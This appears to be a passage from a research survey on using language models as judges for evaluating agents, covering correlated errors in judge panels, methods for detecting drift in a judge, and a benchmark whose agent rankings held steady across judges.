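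Panels of different models can remove errors specific to one model, but not errors the models share. Kohli's nine judges decided how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. On one set of 1,000 items, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On two other sets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Giving more weight to the better judges, or estimating each judge's typical mistakes, closed at most 11% of the gap.

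Panels can help even when their judges' errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, a panel of 21 judge set-ups outperformed every individual judge, although the 21 were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.53 between set-ups from the same model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

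Making a panel of judges more independent doesn't always make it more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six frontier models, which raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On general preference questions, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. On safety questions, where the frontier models had a smaller advantage, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

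Those panels all judged short texts. For whole trajectories, Ameur and colleagues report a dependence of 0.41 to 0.70 between pairs of judges on AgentRewardBench when comparing episodes with the same true outcome and similar length. These numbers come from the same earlier analysis, and two of the three judges share an underlying model. If this measure can be treated as a correlation, the three judges together gave about as much information as 1.3 to 1.6 independent judges.

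Dependence of that size also undermines a method that replaces human labels with agreement between judges. If three judges err independently, any agreement beyond chance must come from the true outcome, and its strength can be used to calculate both the judges' accuracy and the agent's success rate. But if the same confident closing message misleads all three, the calculation counts their shared mistake as evidence of success. In simulations, the method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as dependence grew, while the error from randomly auditing 10% of episodes stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 points.

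### Separating a changed judge from a changed agent

Error rates can also go out of date. A company may update the model behind a judge without notice, or a colleague may tighten the grading prompt. If an agent's scores then fall, the developer can't tell from the scores alone whether the agent or the judge has changed.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a fixed set of human-labelled items to separate changes in the judge from changes in the work it grades. The current judge regrades one of these items at regular intervals, alongside its normal work. The items and their labels never change, so if the judge's scores move relative to the human ones, the judge must have changed. If live scores fall while scores on the fixed items hold steady, the judge is probably not the cause.

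Li tested this on single responses, with 200 fixed items and one regrade for every five live items. In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge partway through, which raised average scores by at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant replies and 50 of 60 on summaries. In the second test, a stricter prompt lowered the scores. The method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant replies and in every run on summaries, provided it waited up to 300 live items for the fixed items to confirm a fall.

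The method depends heavily on the number of fixed items. With 50 of them and one regrade for every 20 live items, it detected the new model in only 4 of 60 runs. In a test with an artificial drop in the judge's scores, the method with the same set misattributed the drop in 98 of 120 runs, because the live scores triggered an alarm long before the fixed items did. A common alternative is to repeat an ordinary significance test after every regrade. On assistant replies, this raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

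For agents, the fixed items would be stored trajectories. These should include long ones, since an update could change how the judge handles fifty-step trajectories without affecting its verdicts on five-step ones. The method still can't detect every change in the judge's error rates. If a new version of the agent takes twice as many steps, an unchanged judge may start rejecting more of its successes. The judge's verdicts on the fixed trajectories would stay the same, so the developer would blame the agent for a drop in scores caused by the judge's weakness on long episodes. The developer would need fresh labels on the new agent's episodes to discover the mistake.

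### A ranking that survived the judge

Judge error doesn't always change a ranking. Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDBENCH*, tested nine agents on 1,600 office tasks in seven languages, such as updating a spreadsheet and emailing a colleague about it. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 regrade the open-ended parts, and compared the verdicts with human labels on 400 items. The agents' ranking was identical under all three judges and under the human labels. The judges were slightly lenient, passing 50.4% to 52.8% of emails, while people passed 49.7%. A majority vote of the judges agreed with people slightly more than any single judge did, with chance-adjusted agreement of 0.84 compared with 0.76 to 0.81.

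The agents' trajectories differed greatly in length, the condition that causes trouble in Ameur and colleagues' theorem. On tasks they completed, GPT-5 averaged 7.5 steps and EuroLLM-9B averaged 19.5. But the judge read only the finished email or note, after a program had checked it for required keywords, and answered yes or no to a set of criteria. There is little reason to expect a judge to be more accurate on one agent than on another when their emails are similar in length and purpose.

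Judges also decided very little of the result, because programs made about 89% of the checks, for instance by reading a spreadsheet cell or confirming that a file existed. Switching judges changed the pass rate on emails or notes by at most 2.4 points, or about 0.3 points across all checks. The effect on completed tasks could be larger, because one failed check fails the whole task. Most agents with neighbouring ranks differed by more than that, but the top three scored 49.2%, 48.8% and 48.0%, so their order would probably be the first to change if judges made more of the checks.
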